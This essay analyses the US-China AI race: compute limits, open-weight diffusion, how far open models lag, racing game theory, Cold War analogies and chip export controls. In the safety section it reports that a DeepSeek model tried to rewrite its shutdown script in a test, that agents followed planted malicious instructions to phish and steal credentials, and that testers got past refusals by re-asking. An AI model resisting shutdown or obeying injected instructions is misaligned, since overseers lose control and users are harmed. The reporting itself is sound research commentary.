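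This works only if chips are what limits the number of AI workers. Companies also have to find jobs for them:

AI workers in use = the smaller of (compute ÷ compute per worker) and (jobs that companies are ready to hand over)

Suppose again that country A has 900 units of compute, country B has 100, and each AI worker needs one unit. If companies in each country have 2,000 jobs ready for AI workers, A runs 900 workers and B runs 100. If companies in each country have only 150 jobs ready, A runs 150 and B still runs 100. A has nine times as much compute as B in both cases, but only 1.5 times as many AI workers in the second.

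In 2026, a shortage of chips often limited the use of AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Moonshot stopped accepting new users in July because it was short of computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

Other Chinese chips have sat idle. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites a 2025 report that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Local governments there had offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half. Because chips can sit idle, a count of installed chips can overstate how many AI workers a country is running. The idle capacity doesn't prove that Chinese companies lack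 work for AI, since the sites may have weak chips or be too far from customers.

*The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that electricity, data and skilled people can also be the limit. American data centres of all kinds used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and China's used about 140. The ratio is at most 1.7 to 1, far smaller than the gap in AI chips. China also consumes about twice as much electricity overall as the United States. If it got more chips, it could probably power them more easily than American companies can power theirs.

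### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Heim that wide use matters more than having the best model, but he thinks the main limit is people. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economy, and that dominating the newest industry matters less. He looks at three industrial revolutions:

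- Britain pulled ahead in the first because its mechanics and engineers put iron machinery to use in many trades. Ding gives less weight to its famous cotton mills.
- The United States overtook Britain in the second, although Germany led in chemicals. American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to another, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
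- Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, because computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had more software engineers.

The Japanese case counts against the view that a lead in chips is a lead in national power. But Japan sold its chips to everyone, while the United States is trying to keep the best chips from China.

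If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in models hardly matters, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. A country would gain more from training engineers who can fit AI into a hospital or a warehouse than from training a slightly better model. AI could break this pattern, since no earlier technology could do the work of the engineers who installed it. If AI agents can install and adapt other AI systems, a shortage of skilled people will hold companies back less, and a shortage of chips will hold them back more.

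Ding doesn't think China is bound to win a contest over adoption. In earlier work he argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

### Luong's two loops

Luong is more worried about China's ability to spread AI. She describes two feedback loops. In the first, Chinese labs publish their weights, developers around the world adapt the models, and the labs build on each other's work. In the second, factories and logistics companies use those models, collect data that isn't on the internet, and use it to improve the models.

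Nvidia researchers estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than the leading ones and can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work. A factory that checks its products with cameras needs only a small vision model trained on its own production line, which can run on a cheap processor in the building. The tenfold advantage in computing power that Heim describes matters little for this kind of work, because data-centre chips don't limit it. It does matter for AI agents that write software or do research, which need large models and a lot of computing.

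Luong has good evidence for the first loop. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 to 337, while the number of American ones grew from 213 to 622. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models also show how labs build on each other's work.

The second loop is mostly a prediction. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year. That saving is modest, and the example doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Chinese law also makes it hard for the big apps to share personal data with AI developers. China's factories could still turn out to be a large advantage, as Chan and Graylin also expect, but there is little evidence for this so far.

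### Downloads and users

Chinese models lead in downloads but trail on other measures of how widely models have spread. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that they made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, over the year to July, the largest share of any country. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) gives the site's August figures for individual companies. The other figures below come from the Chinese ranking firm AICPB, RAND and Microsoft, all cited by Luong.

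| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Hugging Face over six months, August 2026 | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million | Alibaba's Qwen over 3 billion |
| Visits to the most popular chatbot's website, December 2025 | ChatGPT 5.7 billion | DeepSeek 451 million |
| Share of visits to leading chatbots' websites, August 2025 | 93 per cent | At most 7 per cent |
| Share of people using AI, second half of 2025 | 28.3 per cent | 16.3 per cent |

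Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model. A server can download the same model many times, and the most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small one from ByteDance that captions videos. Web visits undercount the use of open-weight models, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't visit a website. Epoch AI notes that Chinese models rank high on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but that most Claude users don't go through it.

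Microsoft's figures come closest to what Ding cares about, although its data on China are weaker. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so even at its lower rate of use it would have more than twice as many users. If those users shared a tenth as much compute as American users, each would have less than a twentieth of what an American user has. That fits Heim's argument, since a shortage of chips limits how much work each user can hand to an AI, even if it doesn't stop people from trying one.

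The country that publishes a model may not gain the most from it. Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and about as good as leading American models. The savings go to an American company, and if the model runs in the United States, it counts as part of the American AI workforce. Free Chinese models strengthen Heim's case in one way, because once everyone can use the same models, countries differ mainly in their chips and their ability to use them.

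Publishing a model does bring its country influence. Luong warns that if developers everywhere start from Chinese models, Chinese labs will shape technical standards and the security of systems far beyond China. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, the CSIS analyst Williams (2026) thinks that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

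A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it needs more tokens for each task. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both the same score. But in September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results on 13 benchmarks.

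### How far open models trail

Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to ten months, depending on who measures the gap. Epoch AI compares scores on its Capabilities Index and lists separate results for cyber skills in *Open-weight models*. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, combines 17 public and private tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyber skills.

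| Source | Period or model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber skills, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
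| AISI | Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI used a lenient test to estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months. It took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

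The gap in points suggests an even longer lag. It averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. For general ability, about eight months is a better guess than four. That estimate leaves out closed models that companies haven't released.

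AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from that February. On long simulated attacks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November, though this comparison rests on fewer tests. AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

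### Why some companies are publishing less

Meta was the leading American advocate of open weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but the next year the company did not release its largest Llama 4 model. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Luong attributes the change partly to Meta's concern that Chinese labs, especially DeepSeek, had used Llama to improve their own models. Zuckerberg has also reportedly said that Meta would not publish a model capable of superintelligence. The company says it will "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Other American companies have moved toward open weights. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia released another in March 2026.

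Money is one reason Chinese companies limit open release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July but requires commercial licences for large-scale use. Alibaba offered some of its spring models only through its own service, but in August it promised to publish its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Open release attracts talent, investors and customers, which a little-known lab needs more than a large company does.

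Beijing could restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Xi Jinping called for more open source in July, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that he also called for security and control in the same speech, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. In October, the government proposed export controls on AI. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the flow of open models, although it wasn't doing so yet.

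Safety has become a reason too. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy under which its models need separate approval for online service and for release as open weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before it publishes weights, the company will test a model without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek will give the model one of three ratings:

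- **L1:** weaker than the best open model. DeepSeek can publish it under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model, but behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** at least as strong as the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only if an analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

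The ratings depend on what other companies release. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next one could fall from L2 to L1 without being any safer. The policy also compares DeepSeek's models with closed ones that customers can use. If American companies release their strongest models instead of keeping them to themselves, a DeepSeek model that would have been L3 becomes L2 and gets an easier review.

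The policy also relies on DeepSeek's own judgement. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee draws its members from the company's teams, including product and operations, and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

### What publishing the weights does to safety

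When people use a closed model, its developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. As AISI explains, a developer permanently loses all of these options once it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the model and run it privately. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

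In CAISI's jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of requests and American models with 8 per cent, which shows how much refusal training can vary. The gap matters most when users can only send the model text. A skilled person who has the weights can remove the refusals even from a well-defended model, so the American models' refusals would protect people much less if those models were free to download.

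Weak safeguards also endanger people who use the model for ordinary work. CAISI built agents on R1-0528 and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents were handling. These agents were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow the instructions, and some sent phishing emails or stole login details in the simulation. A country that quickly adopts the cheapest model across its economy may therefore become easier to attack.

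Removing the filters can change a model's own behaviour as well. In a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Some research on how models work requires the weights, and a hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone. Defenders can use open models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach.

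### Whether a lead in chips protects anyone

An attacker needs very few chips to run a published model. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each they take up 2,400 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so one copy fits on about 30 H100s:

2,400 ÷ 80 = 30

A criminal group could rent that many, and smaller models need far fewer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year of their release. In October 2026 its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. A national lead in chips doesn't prevent attacks like these, which cost about $1,000 each to develop.

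A lead in chips can give defenders time, as long as it keeps American models ahead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights. In 41 attempts, the model never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

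But Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do against a well-guarded company. A small business with poor security is a more realistic target, and anyone can now download a model that can sometimes break into one.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. American companies could also use their extra chips to run more AI systems on defence. Both measures help only if organisations act on what the AI finds. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The hospital is limited by how many staff it has who can install the fixes, which is closer to Ding's account than to Heim's.

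American companies can hold back a new model to give defenders more time to fix the flaws it finds, which also delays distillation. This works best for software, which developers can often repair within weeks. A few months' warning helps much less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to produce.

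## How a misjudged lead causes needless racing

Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two to fourteen months, and nobody outside the labs can check them against unreleased models. American companies and officials still have to act on some estimate. If they underestimate their lead, they give up safety work they had time to do, and if they overestimate it, they may slow down too much and let China pass them.

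### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how a lead affects caution. With two teams, it works like this:

- Each team has a capability, which it can't change during the race.
- Each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability plus (1 − s), so a team can raise its score by cutting safety. The paper subtracts s from capability, which ranks the teams in the same order.
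- The team with the higher score builds the AI first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by D. To win, the trailing team has to make up the difference by cutting its safety below s − D, where s is the leader's safety. If it cuts to just below that level, its expected payoff is about s − D. If it doesn't bother, the leader wins, and the trailing team can expect s × (1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when:

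s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D ÷ e

The leader can set its safety as high as D ÷ e without tempting the trailing team to undercut it. Safety can't go above 1, so the leader picks the smaller of 1 and D ÷ e, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

If enmity (e) is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4, the leader picks a safety level of 0.5. It could be twice as careful if the gap doubled to 0.8 or enmity halved to 0.4. Chip controls are meant to widen the gap, but they could also increase enmity. If they widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.375, even though its lead had grown by half.

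A leading lab's caution depends on its lead over its nearest rival, which for an American lab is usually another American lab. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams dislike each other equally, but American labs presumably mind losing to each other less than losing to China. A lab could be as careful when an American rival is 0.1 behind and enmity is 0.2 as when a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind and enmity is 0.8, because the lead divided by enmity (D ÷ e) is 0.5 in both cases.

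### Two ways to misjudge the gap

In this version of the model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the gap. They don't consider a leader who gets it wrong, so applying the model to mistaken beliefs goes beyond their paper. It also takes a further assumption, that the trailing team knows the true gap and can see how careful the leader is being. With e at 0.8:

| True gap | Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
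|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Leader | 50 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.125 | Leader | 87.5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | Leader | 87.5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Trailing team, with safety just under 0.4 | About 60 per cent |

A leader that is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead cuts its safety to a quarter of the level at which it could still win, so the extra 37.5 points of risk are needless. A leader that really is only 0.1 ahead takes the same risk, but it would lose if it were more careful.

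A leader that thinks it is 0.4 ahead when it is only 0.1 ahead loses the race. The trailing team can win with safety just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth about 0.4 to it, compared with 0.1 if it lets the leader win. Disaster is still less likely than if the leader had known its true lead, because the trailing team doesn't have to cut its safety very far. A small overestimate is more dangerous. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and thinks it is 0.12 ahead, it picks a safety level of 0.15, the trailing team wins with safety just under 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 per cent.

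The underestimate in the table reduces the leader's expected payoff more than the overestimate does. The underestimate lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125, and the overestimate lowers it from 0.125 to 0.08. When the true lead is small, the leader does badly even if it knows the lead is small.

Both teams would gain from an agreement to choose total safety. With a gap of 0.1 and no agreement, the leader's expected payoff is 0.125 and the trailing team's is 0.025. Under the agreement, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.2, eight times as much for each. But the trailing team could then win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9, so the agreement would need inspections.

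Accurate information can make a race more dangerous. If the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 0.6, and e is 0.8, the paper's formulas give a 75 per cent chance of disaster when everyone knows both capabilities, and 62.5 per cent when neither team knows even its own. The risk is higher with full information because two teams that learn they are nearly equal take almost no safety precautions.

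The model leaves out chips, money and time, so nobody can enter a nine-to-one lead in compute or a six-month lead in models into its formula. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although careful work sometimes prevents expensive failures. It also assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain knowledge of capabilities, enmity that differs between teams, and a race that happens in steps as possible refinements. The last may matter most here, because a real leader that finds a rival closer than it thought can speed up again.

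### What cheaper compute does to safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as given, but AI developers buy much of theirs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put compute into a racing model. Each developer buys compute at some price and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Three numbers determine what happens when the price changes:

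- α is how quickly safety improves with the compute a developer spends on it.
- β is how quickly performance improves with the compute a developer spends on that.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

If a developer multiplies its spending on both by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

c^(α − θβ)

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on safety and on performance. If α and β are both 0.5, and the developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster:

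| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 times | 83 per cent |
| 1 | No change | 80 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.84 times | 77 per cent |

Jensen and colleagues found that when all developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, meaning that capable systems become dangerous faster than extra safety research can make up for. Nobody has measured θ for 2026 systems, so we can't tell from the model whether a chip shortage would make developers more or less careful.

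The results for a single favoured developer are closer to the contest between countries. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, because its rivals can barely compete and it can spend freely on safety. When θ isn't low, a modest discount can make safety worse, because the favoured developer buys more performance and the race continues.

Chip controls raise China's costs instead of lowering America's, but they also widen the gap between the two countries' costs. If the result carries over, an overwhelming American advantage would be safe, but a moderate one might be worse than none. This partly supports Anthropic's wish for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also means that officials who expect an overwhelming lead and get a moderate one could make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues add that a favoured developer won't necessarily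 slow down if it wants advanced AI soon for its own sake. Trump and Huang both want to go fast whatever anyone else does.

When one developer is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often safer to help its less careful rival. The rival cuts more corners under pressure, so easing the pressure on it can do more good. This is in tension with the idea that a cautious country should have as large an advantage as possible. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, which is weaker than a proof.

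### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of deploying their first. Many politicians concluded that the United States was falling behind, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

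The gap favored the United States. In September 1961, after spy satellites began photographing Soviet territory, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four ready for use. The United States had dozens of ICBMs, at least 80 missiles on submarines and hundreds of heavy bombers.

The early estimates were largely about what Soviet factories could produce, but many Americans took them as forecasts of what Moscow would deploy, a mistake that is also easy to make with chip counts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made things worse by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because secret U-2 spy flights had found little sign of deployed missiles, but he couldn't publish that evidence without revealing the flights.

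The United States kept building missiles after the gap disappeared. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap. Yet by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBMs. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

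The fear of a surprise missile attack also reduced safety. The US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that Soviet missiles couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

### The German atomic bomb

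In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled from the Nazis feared that Germany would build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable because Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a heavy-water plant in Norway.

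By the summer of 1942 Germany was no longer seriously competing to build an atomic bomb, but only the Germans could have known this. That June, Heisenberg discussed the nuclear research with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and kept the programme small. In August the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The United States spent about $2 billion on its bomb and employed about 125,000 people at the peak, while the German programme cost about 8 million reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million.

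An American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project only to deter Hitler, left. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project's focus shifted to the war against Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its scientists had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered.

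The missile gap was a poor estimate that better evidence could have corrected earlier. The decision to build the atomic bomb was a sensible response to uncertainty in 1942, and the failure was keeping the same pace after the evidence changed. An AI company that speeds up out of fear of China may find it just as hard to slow down. By the time it learns that the fear was wrong, its investors, customers and American rivals will give it other reasons to continue.

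### Race talk in 2026

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, several American leaders answered by pointing to China. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

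The first of Johnson's two claims is much stronger. If American companies stopped indefinitely and China's didn't, China would probably catch up eventually, whichever published estimate of its lag is right. The second claim, that any law Congress passed in a hurry would lose the race, doesn't follow. Alexander estimates that testing and disclosure rules would shorten American companies' lead by three to six days. Refusing even those rules because of China is the reasoning Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", and with a lead of several months it looks like needless racing.

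Sacks had made a similar argument in June, putting the American lead at six to nine months and warning that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Chhabra gave the same figure in July as a reason to crack down on distillation. In September, Sacks told companies that feared their own unreleased models to slow down if they wanted to, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a month's delay shortens the lead over China by the same amount whether a company chooses it or a law requires it. Sacks therefore seems to object to regulation itself at least as much as to lost time.

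The Trump administration has sometimes accepted delay. In June it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States has no AI safety law that would allow such a block. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were alone in wanting AI to accelerate without government rules, and contrasted Trump's position with Xi's.

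Beijing treated the slowdown plan as part of the contest. Its foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the headline of Stan's article, Beijing calls the plan a Cold War script, but the phrase came from a Global Times commentary, not a ministry.

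Amodei had made that reading easy. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead, yet also said that slowing down worldwide would need China's cooperation. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

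Global Times speaks for a government with an interest in getting more chips, so its experts' claims are weak evidence about American motives but better evidence of how the proposal sounds in China. If Chinese leaders believe that American companies won't really slow down, an offer to pace AI development won't persuade them to slow down either.

### Whether race talk can start a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that American talk of a race could push China into one it hasn't yet joined. They distinguish general competition in AI from a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They say China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the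 nuclear arms race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip rules, which would be odd for a government that believed it was in a decisive race.

They see three dangers in such a race. The United States could lose it. The race could provoke a war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. And people could lose control of the AI, because both sides would have less time to make it safe.

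In a 2025 strategy document, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, these officials have an enmity of 1 or more. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead picks a safety level of only 0.1.

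Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead would give the United States time to get safety right. They say he assumes that China would let America build superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would then use its lead for safety. But the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. An American monopoly on such a system could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

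The claim that China isn't racing rests mostly on what Chinese leaders say and do in public, a limit that Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about artificial general intelligence. The claim that talk alone could start a race is also hard to test. The clearest evidence of a Chinese reaction involves American actions rather than talk, since chip controls led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Still, the Soviet build-up after the missile gap shows how one side's mistaken fear can give the other a real reason to arm.

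### If the race is real and the lead is thin

Someone who wants the United States to keep advancing its AI could accept this history and still argue that it doesn't apply. During the missile gap, Americans thought they were behind when they were far ahead, and they overestimated the Soviet force more than a hundredfold. In 2026 almost everyone agrees that American models lead, and estimates of how far Chinese models lag differ by a factor of seven at most. DeepSeek's own researchers put the lag at three to six months, which may leave the United States little room for error.

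If American labs stopped, a Chinese company could take the lead even if the Chinese government had no interest in a race. Chinese labs compete with each other and with American companies for customers, and that competition may be enough to push their models forward quickly.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. Soviet scientists, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one about eight weeks later, on 29 August 1949. Theft of a model's weights could similarly shorten an American lead in AI.

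These are good reasons not to stop for a year while China carries on, but much weaker reasons to refuse tests that take days or to oppose a short wait that a regulator could end early if a strong Chinese model appeared. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how long it is compared with the lead, and politicians who cite China against every safety measure alike ignore this.

Some safety work doesn't shorten the lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should share what it learns about aligning AI, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a system. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But alignment methods can also make a model more useful, so sharing them might help Chinese companies compete.

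Better measurement would make both errors less likely, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes. In 1961, satellites could settle the question of the missile gap because ICBMs stood on launch sites that a camera could see. A camera can also find a large data centre, but it can't show how good the models inside are. Tests of published Chinese models help, but they don't cover the ones a lab keeps to itself. Unless governments agree to let inspectors into each other's labs, American officials will probably have to set the length of any pause without knowing their lead to within several months.

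## Export controls that follow from the belief in compute

Since 2022, American officials have tried to widen their lead in AI mainly by limiting the chips that reach China, though they may not be able to measure that lead closely. CSIS argues that the real target of these controls is advanced AI, and that chips matter because the best systems need so many of them. If those systems depend on chips less than officials think, the controls will achieve less than officials expect.

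### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets technical limits for chips. A company needs a licence to send China a chip that exceeds these limits, even if a foreign factory made the chip with American technology. BIS can review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will nearly always refuse, or case by case, which gives the applicant a real chance.

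The main limit is a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip does each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed an export licence if it had a performance score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data quickly with other chips, as large training runs require. Rules of this kind rest on the frontier claim, that the country with more compute has the best models. They do less to limit how many AI workers a country can run, because a copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips.

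### How computing power got through

Nvidia designed chips that stayed just inside the limits. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, had the full processing power of an H100 but slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed and tightened the limits on processing power, including one set at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370.

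The H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, but it reads its memory about 20 per cent faster. A chip running a finished model has to read the active parameters from memory for each token it writes, so the speed of its memory often limits how fast it can write. If those parameters take up 40 gigabytes, the most each chip can write for one user is:

- **H20:** 4,000 gigabytes a second ÷ 40 = 100 tokens a second
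- **H100:** 3,350 gigabytes a second ÷ 40 ≈ 84 tokens a second

The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users at once, because processing power then matters more. Still, export limits aimed at training had allowed the sale of a chip that was good at inference. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

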